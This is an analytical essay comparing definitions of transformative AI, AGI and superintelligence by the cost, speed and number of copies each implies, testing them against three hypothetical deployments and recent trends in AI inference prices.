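doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate)

An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, compared with 3.8 years at 20% and 2.6 years at 30%. Over four years, it grows by 13% at the 3% rate, and to between 2.1 and 2.9 times its original size at rates of 20% to 30%.

Suppose the world produces $120 trillion a year and output would normally grow by 3%. Growing by 30% instead would add an extra $32 trillion in the first year. If all of that came from the professional's $600 task, it would take 54 billion extra tasks, which is over 600 times what Deployment B can do in a year and about an eighth of what Deployment C can do.

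However, a fixed number of copies raises output only once. After Deployment C has been running at full capacity for a year, it adds nothing further to growth unless its owner runs more copies or improves them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) bases its case for a lasting acceleration on an economy's ability to keep adding computers per person, which it can't do with brains. Cotra's definition doesn't specify how long the faster growth must last, so it is unclear whether a two-year boom would qualify.

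### "If used everywhere"

The growth in Cotra's definition is hypothetical. She told the Future of Life Institute that she means systems that would cause the acceleration "if we were just selling them in a free market" and using them wherever they were profitable. If a developer kept such a system for military purposes instead, it would still count as transformative, even if the growth never appeared.

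The profitability condition already accounts for cost. Nobody would pay $60,000 for Deployment A to do work that a professional does equally well for $600, so A would contribute nothing to growth. But the highest price worth paying depends on the task. If no person could do a task and the result was worth $1 million, $60,000 would be a bargain.

The growth target implicitly covers both speed and number of copies, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, makes the role of copies clearer by describing a "transformative model" as a single model that would have an effect as profound as the Industrial Revolution's if many copies of it ran.

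It is less clear whether a shortage of chips counts against the system. Cotra's central estimate was that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that a transformative model built in 2020 would need about ten times as many. An H100 chip does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one copy running at human speed would need about ten chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that copy would cost about $20 an hour to run, a third of what the professional charges.

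Now suppose employers could profitably use a billion copies at that price. They would need 10 billion chips. If only 10 million exist, just a million copies can run. There are two ways to apply Cotra's definition:

- At today's rent of $2 per chip-hour, the system is profitable in a billion jobs. If people used it in all of them, growth would soar, so the system is transformative and the shortage is someone else's problem.
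- Employers competing for scarce chips would push up the rent. Above $6 per chip-hour, a copy costs more than the $60-an-hour professional. The rent would keep rising until only a million uses were still profitable, and those might not be enough for tenfold growth.

Cotra's explanations support both readings. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she described a model that would cause the transition "if many copies of it were deployed everywhere", which assumes the copies already exist. Later in the interview, she described one that would double the economy within a couple of years if someone "dropped it into the world today", where chips are limited. The choice of reading could move the date of transformative AI by the time it takes to build the chips.

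Her forecast estimates when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, not when anyone could run enough copies, so it doesn't settle the question. Its measure of computation also doesn't depend on how fast the model runs. The report measures computation per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, this is the time it takes to read three or four words. A model that reads a thousand times as fast on a thousand times as much hardware therefore uses the same computation per subjective second as one that reads at human speed.

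### Other definitions of transformative AI

Later writers changed either the effect or the condition attached to it. In 2021 Karnofsky proposed a more specific target, PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), meaning AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology. The definition requires this ability but doesn't specify how much faster research must become. If machine scientists cost as much as human ones and were no more numerous, research might continue at about the same pace. Karnofsky predicted a dramatic acceleration because AI could help produce more and better AI, but his definition doesn't require one.

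The Forecasting Research Institute used two definitions in a survey that followed its 2022 forecasting tournament, according to Rose Hadshar and the institute. It counted AGI as having arrived once "cheap AI systems" could fully substitute for human workers, or once AI had transformed the world just as profoundly in some other way. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, used similar wording for a 2022 prize on AI forecasting. The definition requires a low cost but gives no figure. It also requires some speed, because a very slow system couldn't fully substitute for a paramedic or a simultaneous interpreter.

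For transformative AI, the survey required inflation-adjusted world GDP in some year to exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing with the previous peak prevents a recovery from counting. If output fell from 100 to 85 and then rose to 98, growth would be 15%, but output would still be below its old peak. The growth threshold is lower than in Cotra's definition, but the growth must actually happen. AI doesn't have to be the cause, so a boom from cheap fusion power would count as transformative AI. The choice of definition made a large difference to the forecasts. Among superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier tournaments, the median forecast was a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 but only 3.8% for transformative AI.

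*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, required transformative AI to replace humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. Cotra's definition doesn't require AI to replace anyone. She noted in her report that machines that "merely complement human workers" could be transformative, for example by making each engineer many times more productive.

*The Economics of p(doom)* uses the same term for AI that lets machines do "every economically valuable task better than humans", a definition much closer to AGI. It requires a wider range of abilities than Cotra's definition and sets no limit on price. A version of Deployment A would qualify if it did every job slightly better than people, even if almost nobody could afford to use it. *The Economics of p(doom)* nevertheless includes a date from Cotra's model in its list of forecasts for transformative AI.

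*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, uses the term "transformative AGI" because "AGI" alone could also describe systems that work more slowly, at a smaller scale or at greater expense. The contest's definition required AI to do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less".

Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, has used two definitions. His Open Philanthropy report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, summarises Cotra's definition as AI that "drives" world output to grow at 20% to 30% a year. This summary omits the assumption about use, so a system kept in a military laboratory would no longer qualify. In later work on how fast AI might take over economic tasks, Davidson counted the tasks that AI could "readily perform", meaning that organisations could make the necessary changes within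 a year and that making them would be profitable. The one-year limit applies to adopting the AI, not to how quickly the AI works. This limit, which Cotra's definition lacks, excludes a system that would be profitable only after a decade of reorganising hospitals or factories.

| Definition | Cost | Speed | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: comparison with past revolutions | Absorbed | Absorbed | Absorbed |
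| Karnofsky: most jobs | Stated: similar to employing people | Silent | Silent |
| Cotra: tenfold growth if used | Absorbed through profitability | Absorbed through growth | Absorbed, or taken for granted |
| PASTA | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| "Cheap AI systems" | Stated, without a figure | Absorbed through full substitution | Unclear |
| World GDP above 115% of its peak | Absorbed | Absorbed | Absorbed |
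| Davidson: "readily perform" | Absorbed through profitability | Absorbed through profitability | Silent |

### Deployments A, B and C

To compare the definitions, suppose the system behind the three deployments can do almost any job, including scientific research, as well as a professional.

| Definition | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: most jobs | No: 100 times the human cost | Yes | Yes |
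| Cotra: tenfold growth if used | No: unprofitable | Only with far more copies | Probably |
| PASTA | Yes, by ability | Yes | Yes |
| "Cheap AI systems" | No | Doubtful: no cheaper than people | Yes |
| World GDP above 115% of its peak | No | No | Only if customers use enough of it |
| Davidson: "readily perform" | No | Doubtful: no saving for the employer | Yes |

PASTA is the only definition in the table that A meets, and it has no requirement for speed or cost. Suppose a new technology takes 1,000 person-years of research. A single copy of A would need almost 2,300 years and $12 billion, while human scientists could do the work for $120 million. A can therefore automate the research without speeding it up. Deployment B could finish in 20 hours if the work divided perfectly, but real research would take much longer because experiments depend on earlier results.

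Deployment B is the hardest case for Cotra's definition. In the interview with Filan, she imagined a "virtual human" that could do what a remote worker does "about as well and about as cheaply and quickly". She thought this would be enough for transformative AI, though probably more than necessary. B closely fits that description, but its 100,000 copies add the equivalent of only 438,000 workers to a world with billions. Employers also save nothing by replacing people with B, because it costs as much as they do. B would have a large effect if companies could keep adding copies at the same price, since the supply of skilled workers could then double in a year or two instead of over generations. Cotra's claim is therefore plausible for a system that can be copied quickly, but not for B at its current size.

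C, by contrast, has plenty of capacity, but there may not be enough useful work for it. If C could do only the professional's one task, the price of that task would collapse long before the extra output reached $32 trillion. C's effect on growth therefore depends on the range of work it can do as well as on its cost, speed and number of copies.

### Regulation, adoption and the physical world

Critics object that a system's effect depends on more than the system itself. Governments may ban the system from some jobs, companies may be slow to reorganise, and factories and laboratories may not be able to keep up. Morris and colleagues raised a similar objection to defining AGI by economic value.

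Cotra accepted this dependence because Open Philanthropy cared about AI for what it might do to the world, and she told Filan that a definition by impact isolates that concern. It also avoids side arguments about whether the AI is one program or many, or whether an AI that "can't love" counts. She admitted that the drawback was a "lack of concreteness", and said that she and her colleagues used more specific models to plan their strategy.

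Cotra told a story on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that shows what can go wrong with defining AGI by ability. On a panel, some people predicted that within five years AI would do everything the best human experts can do, but that over the following ten years it would create more jobs than it destroyed. When Cotra questioned how the two predictions fit together, they backed away from the moderator's demanding definition of AGI and suggested that AGI more or less existed already. It would have been much harder to claim that AI already met a definition based on tenfold growth.

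Her "if used" clause removes part of the objection, because whether a system qualifies no longer depends on a developer's decision to withhold it or, on the most natural reading, on how long companies take to adopt it. The clause is less clear about regulation, because a "free market" might mean one with today's laws or one with no restrictions on AI. The difference would be very large in medicine or law.

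When the Future of Life Institute asked about regulation, Cotra replied that AI would be used mainly in areas with few rules, such as programming, trading, virtual reality and entertainment. This is reasonable, but those areas would have to grow very fast. If they make up a fifth of the economy and everything else grows at 3%, they must grow by 138% in the first year to bring total growth to 30%, or by 88% to bring it to 20%.

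Physical work also limits how much AI could raise output. Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work* used an AI model to classify the tasks in US occupations and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. If AI took over all of these at negligible cost and the freed workers moved to the remaining 66%, output could rise by at most 52% (1 ÷ 0.66 = 1.52). This assumes that each task takes an equal share of working time and that AI doesn't make physical work more productive.

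Whether that counts as transformative depends on how quickly it happens. If companies used the AI everywhere at once, output would jump by 52% within a year, which is more than any of the growth definitions require. If adoption took ten years, the AI would add about 4 percentage points a year, bringing total growth to around 7%. The same system could therefore meet Cotra's definition, which is based on a hypothetical effect, but fail the 115% rule, which requires actual growth.

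Cotra expected AI to speed up physical work too. She pointed out that AI could design cheaper and faster robots, and she doubted that the physical economy would lag the digital one by more than ten years. In drug development, AI might not shorten trials in animals or people, but it could choose better candidates to test. She acknowledged that waiting for physical results would be a serious delay for systems that think much faster than people. At Deployment C's speed, a system would do the equivalent of 50 years of human thinking during a one-year trial. She expected such systems to put more effort into accurate simulations and to run more experiments in parallel.

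### Judging the effect in advance

The 115% rule is easy to check, but only after the year has ended and statisticians have published world GDP. At 20% to 30% growth, the economy would already look very different by then. Karnofsky's description based on scientific research could take even longer to apply, because people would have to agree on which technology mattered most. Cotra's definition can apply before any growth occurs, but then it depends on an estimate of what would happen under conditions that may never exist. Economists could disagree about that estimate indefinitely.

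Cotra dealt with this by forecasting something easier to measure, the year when a developer could afford the computing to train a transformative model. She estimated how much computing that would take from comparisons with the brain and evolution. Epoch AI suspected that she would have used the same estimates under somewhat different definitions of transformative AI. If so, the growth figure showed why the forecast mattered but had little effect on the predicted date.

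The definition also doesn't specify which abilities are enough to make a system transformative, and Cotra changed her mind about this. In 2020 she assumed that a transformative system would need to learn new things about as efficiently as people do. By 2022 she thought that a system good at programming might be enough, even if it relied mostly on what it had memorised, because it could speed up AI research. In her example, the field in 2040 still needs ten years of research to produce transformative AI, and a system that makes research ten times faster reduces this to one year. The definition leaves unclear whether transformative AI arrives in 2040, with the system that speeds up the research, or in 2041, with the system that the research produces.

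A definition based on growth can also exclude some of the changes that originally worried Open Philanthropy. A government might use an AI surveillance system to make its rule permanent while the economy grew by 1% a year. Karnofsky's detailed definition could include that system because it lists surveillance separately. Cotra's would include it only if the same AI could also have produced tenfold growth in a free market, which a system that only recognised faces and read messages probably could not do.

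## Definitions that state a price, a speed or a number of copies

Readers have to work out from Cotra's growth figure how cheap, fast and numerous an AI system would have to be. Other definitions state at least one of these quantities. The large surveys of AI researchers give a price, Anthropic's chief executive gives a speed and a number of copies, and the AI 2027 forecasters once gave all three.

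### "Better and more cheaply"

Katja Grace, whose 2015 note distinguished human-level AI from human-level AI at human cost, later led surveys of AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task ...". They tell respondents to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

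A parallel question is about occupations instead of tasks. An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines could do it without help, again "better and more cheaply than human workers", and "full automation of labor" means that every occupation is fully automatable.

The price has been part of the definition since the first survey in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports that survey, says the social consequences would be profound if machines did all tasks "more cost effectively". Other surveys have used the initials HLMI without a price. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces the questionnaire that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used in 2012 and 2013, in which HLMI can do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, machines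 need only be able to do all or almost all the tasks that people can do now. A system as expensive as Deployment A could meet either of these definitions, but not Grace's.

Even Grace's surveys, which include price in their definition of HLMI, leave it out for narrower milestones such as folding laundry. A milestone counts as feasible once "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". A lab might meet that standard with a system that costs $60,000 a task, so the surveys' dates for single tasks and for HLMI measure different things.

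Suppose the system behind the three deployments can do every task slightly better than people. Deployment A doesn't meet the HLMI definition because it costs 100 times as much as a professional. Deployment B narrowly misses because it costs the same as a professional, and the definition requires it to cost less. Deployment C does cost less, so it meets the definition.

A slow machine can also meet the definition. If the system took 1,000 hours (about six weeks) to do a ten-hour job but cost only $6, it would still be cheaper than the professional. HLMI covers every task, including some with a built-in time limit, such as interpreting a live speech or restarting a heart, so the definition implies a minimum speed for those tasks but not for others, such as writing a report. It also sets no number of copies, and the wording for occupations requires only that machines "could be built" to do the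 work.

"More cheaply" also doesn't specify whether the price of a task includes a share of the training cost. Suppose the system cost $10 billion to train. Spread over 10 million tasks, that adds $1,000 to each, so C's $6 task costs $1,006, well above the professional's $600. Spread over 10 billion tasks, it adds only $1. If training counts towards the price, whether a machine is cheaper than a person depends partly on how many copies are at work.

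### Why tasks and occupations got different dates

For the 2023 survey, Grace and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of them, 2,778 people, responded. The HLMI question went to 1,714 people and the occupations question to 774. The table gives the year by which each survey's combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
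|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates are now mainly of historical interest, since the latest come from October 2023. Grace ran another survey in 2024 and, in *FAQ* in October 2025, described the results as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from April 2026, still treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

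Both definitions contain the phrase "better and more cheaply than human workers", so they give no reason to attribute the gap to a delay of decades between machines being able to do the work and being able to do it cheaply. If machines can do every task more cheaply, and coordinating the tasks in a job is itself a task, they can do every job more cheaply too.

The survey randomly assigned some participants to one question and some to the other, according to the results page quoted in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The two groups therefore did not differ in any systematic way, so the difference in their answers must come mostly from the questions.

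Grace and her colleagues say they don't know why the HLMI and occupations questions got different answers. They note that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants, AI researchers and a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem further off.

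In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two more possibilities. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. The second misreading also appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which describes full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment", although the survey's wording explicitly excludes it.

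The first possibility fits less well with the answers to another question in the survey. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and in science (77). If they had been thinking mainly of robots, they would probably have named manual jobs such as plumbing.

Small changes in question wording also moved the forecast date for HLMI alone. Respondents who gave a year for each probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Both groups saw the same definition, including its price condition.

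### Five times the price of a person

A definition can also state a price above the human one. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of specialists and successful forecasters considered a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.
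- Its inference cost is at most five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

The panel's price limit is five times $600, or $3,000. Deployment A is still 20 times too expensive, while B and C qualify on price. B is well under the panel's limit, but it fails the researchers' definition because it isn't cheaper than a person.

The cap covers inference, the cost of running the model. It leaves out the wages of anyone who checks the results, which were far higher than the running cost in OpenAI's GDPval study. The word "unaided" in the surveys is stricter, because a machine isn't really working unaided if an expert has to approve every answer. Like the surveys, the panel's definition has no general speed requirement. It doesn't set a number of copies either, although "commercially available" rules out a system that exists only in a laboratory.

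### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, states the other two quantities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He describes a model, probably similar to today's language models, with these properties:

- It is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
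- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, with more skill than the most capable people.
- It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but can control tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The resources used to train it can run millions of copies, and it absorbs information and generates actions at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or the physical world may hold it back.
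- Each copy can work independently on an unrelated task, or all of them can work together "in the same way humans would collaborate", perhaps with groups of copies trained further for particular jobs.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Speed here means how fast the model reads and acts, not how long it takes to finish a job.

The list implies a price without stating one, because the copies have to fit on the hardware that trained the model. Suppose that hardware costs $10 billion a year and "millions" means at least two million. Each copy then costs at most $5,000 a year, or 57 cents an hour. At 10 times human speed, a copy finishes the professional's ten-hour task in one hour, for at most 57 cents.

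This ceiling is lower than C's price. Suppose C's system were as clever as Amodei requires and its owner slowed it to 10 times human speed, with each task still costing $6. Two million copies would cost about $105 billion a year, and $10 billion would pay for only about 190,000. C is fast enough and has far more copies than it needs, but it qualifies only if its training hardware is extremely expensive. A and B fail on speed and number, whatever their price.

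Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats the definition almost word for word, but uses different numbers when it discusses the danger. It asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses and says that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster" than people, yet it gives that country only ten cognitive actions for every one that people take. The two speeds may be compatible, since copies that think hundreds of times faster could still spend much of their time waiting for experiments or for one another. But using "hundreds of times faster" as the threshold would make the definition much stricter.

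### Copies that can also cooperate

The last item on Amodei's list requires skill and suitable software as well as chips. Enough chips will run a million copies on a million unrelated tasks, but to work together, the copies must also be able to divide a project, keep track of each other's decisions and notice when two results conflict.

Many copies of an AI system can run at once and still fail to cooperate. When an agent assigned parts of the seqtk program to 20 subagents, only two reported back before the deadline. A million copies with the same weakness could still answer a million customers' questions, but they would be much worse than a human organisation at designing an aircraft.

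A provider can't serve a group of copies with its own fully retrained weights in the same batch as other groups. Small groups of specialists would therefore be more expensive to run than the same number of identical copies, unless their extra training changed only a small part of the model.

Amodei's definition requires the copies to cooperate only as humans do, and human cooperation has limits. However many people join a project, they can't measure a drug's five-year effects in less than five years. Amodei makes a similar point about experiments that each build on the last. He thinks that many more talented researchers could speed up major discoveries in biology by "10x or more", a modest increase compared with the millions of copies in his definition.

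### The superhuman coder

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* specifies all three quantities in its definition of a "superhuman coder", a narrower milestone than AGI. An AI system meets the definition if an AI company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing the coding for AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This work includes carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones are worth doing.

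The definition also specifies that "30 times as fast" means completing tasks in a thirtieth of the time. The agents need not think or write at 30 times human speed. This avoids the ambiguity in Amodei's version, because speed is measured by the total time a task takes, however quickly the agent performs each step.

The 5% share can be converted into a price once a company's computing budget and number of research engineers are known. Suppose a company has 1,000 research engineers and spends $20 billion a year on computing. It must be able to run 30,000 agents for $1 billion, which is 5% of that spending. If its best engineer needs ten hours for a task, each agent needs 20 minutes and finishes 26,280 such tasks in a year of continuous work.

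highest cost per task = 5% of the computing budget ÷ (number of agents × tasks per agent)

This ceiling comes to $1.27 per task, about a 470th of the professional's $600. Deployment C is faster than the definition requires and has enough copies, but it fails because each task costs $6. If the same company had only 200 engineers, it would need only 6,000 agents, the ceiling would rise to $6.34, and C would pass. A company could therefore reach the milestone without improving its AI, by dismissing engineers or spending more on chips.

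AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later chose a simpler milestone. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts an "Automated Coder", summarised as the full automation of coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The new wording contains no multiples, so speed, cost and number of copies matter only through their effect on the company's choice. Deployment A would fail because it does less than half the work of one person, and a company with 1,000 engineers would give it up without hesitation. Deployment B would probably pass because it can supply hundreds of times as many hours of work as the company's own staff, even though it is no faster or cheaper than an engineer. B fails the earlier definition because it works at human speed.

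Under the older definition, a company could turn an AI into a superhuman coder by dismissing engineers, even if the AI's price stayed the same. The Automated Coder definition avoids this odd result but is harder to check. No company is likely to have to choose between losing all its engineers and losing all its AI, so outsiders would have to guess what it would do. An auditor who knew the company's computing budget and staff numbers could check the older definition by timing the agents and calculating whether they met it.

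| Definition, if the quality of work is high enough | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher surveys: cheaper than people | No | No: same price | Yes |
| Forecasting panel: up to five times the human price | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amodei: millions of copies, 10 to 100 times human speed | No | No: too slow and too few | Only with very expensive training hardware |
| Superhuman coder, at the company with 1,000 engineers | No | No: too slow | No: $6 a task is too much |
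| Automated Coder, at the same company | No | Probably | Yes |

### Faster, more numerous or better

The multiples in these definitions combine advantages that Nick Bostrom had separated in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished three forms of superintelligence:

- Speed superintelligence can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system.
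- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Bostrom used "much faster" to mean something like multiple orders of magnitude, and he left the exact figure to the reader's good sense. Two orders of magnitude would be a factor of 100. Deployment C finishes work 50 times as fast as a person, so it probably falls short even if it can do every kind of intellectual work. The lower part of Amodei's range also falls short. Bostrom's own example was a mind running a million times as fast as a brain, which could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

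Bostrom's standard for collective superintelligence is also high, since companies and scientific communities already combine many minds. Deployment B's 438,000 workers would make a large company but not a new kind of intelligence. C does the work of about 2.2 billion people, which humanity as a whole can match but no organisation can. Bostrom illustrated his standard with an imagined planet that has a million times the Earth's population and the same tools for communicating. If one person in 10 billion has Einstein's talent, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once.

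None of the deployments is a quality superintelligence, because each does its work exactly as well as a professional. Under Bostrom's wording, a much better model that ran as slowly as A would still seem not to qualify, because it would be slower than a human mind. His definition of quality superintelligence includes a minimum speed but no price. The AI Futures Project describes superintelligence as AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, with no minimum speed or price.

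The distinction between the forms matters because extra copies or extra speed may not make up for a lack of skill. A thousand average chess players voting on each move don't play as well as a grandmaster, and one average player given a thousand times as long may not either. Bostrom argued, however, that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. If so, the differences matter most at first, when someone is deciding whether a particular system already meets a definition.

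*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines superintelligence so that an advantage in one measure, such as speed, can substitute for an advantage in another. In the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, defines full AGI as a system that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, without help, and that learns efficiently. Superintelligence far surpasses human abilities in all domains and outperforms "collective human expertise", and its superiority may lie in "generality, quality, speed, and/or other measures". Aguirre also warns that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people and form groups "much larger and more effective than collections of humans".

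On this wording, an AI no wiser than the best human experts could be superintelligent because it was fast enough. Suppose Deployment C's system can do every kind of intellectual work. It is still difficult to classify, because it has an enormous advantage in speed but its work is only as good as an ordinary professional's, below the expert level that Aguirre requires for full AGI. If superintelligence must first meet the standard for AGI, C is neither an AGI nor a superintelligence. If speed alone is enough, C might be a superintelligence without being an AGI. A and B have no such advantage in speed, so they are not superintelligent on either reading.

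Aguirre's definitions don't mention cost, but his illustration of AGI does. He asks readers to combine the ten most competent people they know into one, who "operates quickly" and "works at below minimum wage". For superintelligence, he suggests starting from many AGIs, each far more capable than any human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well. A system could meet the formal definition of AGI while costing as much as A, and most of what readers had imagined about its effects would be wrong.

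### How much the exact numbers matter

There is no obvious reason why a superhuman coder should be 30 times as fast as an engineer rather than 20 times, or why 5% of a budget is the right share. An exact threshold also separates cases that are almost the same. A company with 29 times as many agents as engineers falls short of the threshold, even though nobody could tell its research from that of a company with 30 times as many.

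But readers can at least correct a stated number. Someone who thinks 30 is too demanding can replace both multiples with 10 and repeat the calculation. The company with 1,000 engineers then needs 10,000 agents, each finishing a ten-hour task in an hour, and the maximum cost per task rises from $1.27 to about $11.40. Deployment C qualifies under these thresholds. To adjust "outperform" in OpenAI's charter, a reader would first have to decide what the word means.

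More agents and faster agents both increase the total amount of work, but only faster agents shorten a chain of tasks in which each depends on the one before. Thirty agents per engineer at 30 times human speed do as much work as 90 agents per engineer at 10 times human speed. If the chain takes the engineer 30 days, the faster agents finish it in one day and the slower ones in three. A definition that stated only the total, 900 times the engineers' output, would not distinguish the two cases.

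Amodei's ranges better reflect how hard it is to justify a precise figure, but they are very wide. Two million copies at 10 times human speed are equivalent to 20 million people thinking at once, while nine million copies at 100 times human speed are equivalent to 900 million. For some projects, the difference in speed hardly matters. A project that needs ten years of human thinking and one year of unavoidable experiments takes two years at 10 times human speed and 1.1 years at 100 times. Without the experiments, it takes one year at 10 times human speed and about five weeks at 100 times.

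The same test applies to price. Deployment A reaches the forecasting panel's limit when its cost per task falls from $60,000 to $3,000, and matches the professional at $600. If costs fall tenfold a year, those two dates are about eight months apart, and if they fall threefold a year, about 18 months. When prices fall that quickly, an arbitrary multiple does little harm, and it is much better than having no limit, which would have let A qualify from the start. But if costs fell by only 20% a year, the two dates would be more than seven years apart.

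## What the choice does to forecasts and to claims that AGI has arrived

A definition with a price limit gives a later date than one without if the first capable system costs more than a person. The delay depends on how expensive that system is and how quickly its price falls.

### From possible to affordable

If the cost of a task falls by the same factor every year,

years of delay = log(starting cost ÷ human cost) ÷ log(yearly factor of decline)

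Deployment A costs $60,000 per task, 100 times the $600 that the professional and Deployment B each cost. The delay until Deployment A's cost falls to $600 is two years if prices fall tenfold a year, and about 4.2 years if they fall threefold a year.

Because of the logarithm, a large error in the starting cost can matter less than a modest one in the rate of decline. If the starting cost were $600,000 per task, ten times A's cost, the delay at the tenfold rate would be three years instead of two. When the first capable system is already cheaper than a person, the formula gives a negative number, which means the price limit causes no delay.

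The formula covers only price. A system whose cost had fallen to $600 could still take 100 hours per task and run as a single copy. A forecast for Amodei's "powerful AI", which has to be fast and run as many copies, needs separate estimates of speed and chip supply.

### How quickly a fixed ability gets cheaper

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how the cost of reaching a given test score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by their price at the time, so long chains of reasoning raised a model's cost. Among models that offered the best score for the money, the cost of a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year.

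The rate varied with the difficulty of the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, Gundlach and colleagues attributed a threefold decline a year to better methods. The table applies each rate to Deployment A.

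| Yearly decline in cost | Where the rate comes from | Time for A to fall from $60,000 to $600 |
|---|---|---|
| 31-fold | Highest scores on the science questions | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | Top of the general range | 2 years |
| 5-fold | Bottom of the general range | 2.9 years |
| 3-fold | Better methods alone | 4.2 years |
| 1.7-fold | Lowest scores on the science questions | 8.7 years |

The evidence is weakest for the work most like a professional's job. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software problems, the estimated price decline was 4.7-fold a year. But this estimate was based on only 13 price points, and its 90% interval ranged from a 32-fold yearly fall to a rise of almost half.

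Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for the same score. The cost fell about threefold in those eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch cautions that developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate larger ones, and that such models tend to do better on benchmarks than their general abilities would suggest. The cost of real work may therefore fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

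An older estimate from Epoch AI put the decline in price at between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. It tracked the price per token, so it didn't count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and Epoch no longer considers it ideal evidence. At the 900-fold rate, Deployment A would reach the professional's price in about eight months.

Customers who always buy the newest model may not notice any decline in price. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, grouped models by their place in the market instead of by ability. The price per token halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest group and every 1.55 years for the middle one, but prices for the most expensive models showed almost no trend. On average, reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much per token as other models.

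None of these trends holds speed constant. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest provider they could find for each model, which is often not the fastest. If a definition requires AI to match humans on both price and speed, the delay could therefore be longer than the table suggests.

### Do leading agents cost more than people?

Old abilities get cheaper, but new ones often take more computing. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If the price of computing falls tenfold but the best model uses a hundred times as much, the bill rises tenfold. When the researchers held spending constant, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast.

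METR tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Forecasters often extrapolate this trend. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR lets its agents run until their results stop improving, with little regard for cost. He worried that the trend could become "the Formula 1 of AI performance", a record of what is possible at great expense.

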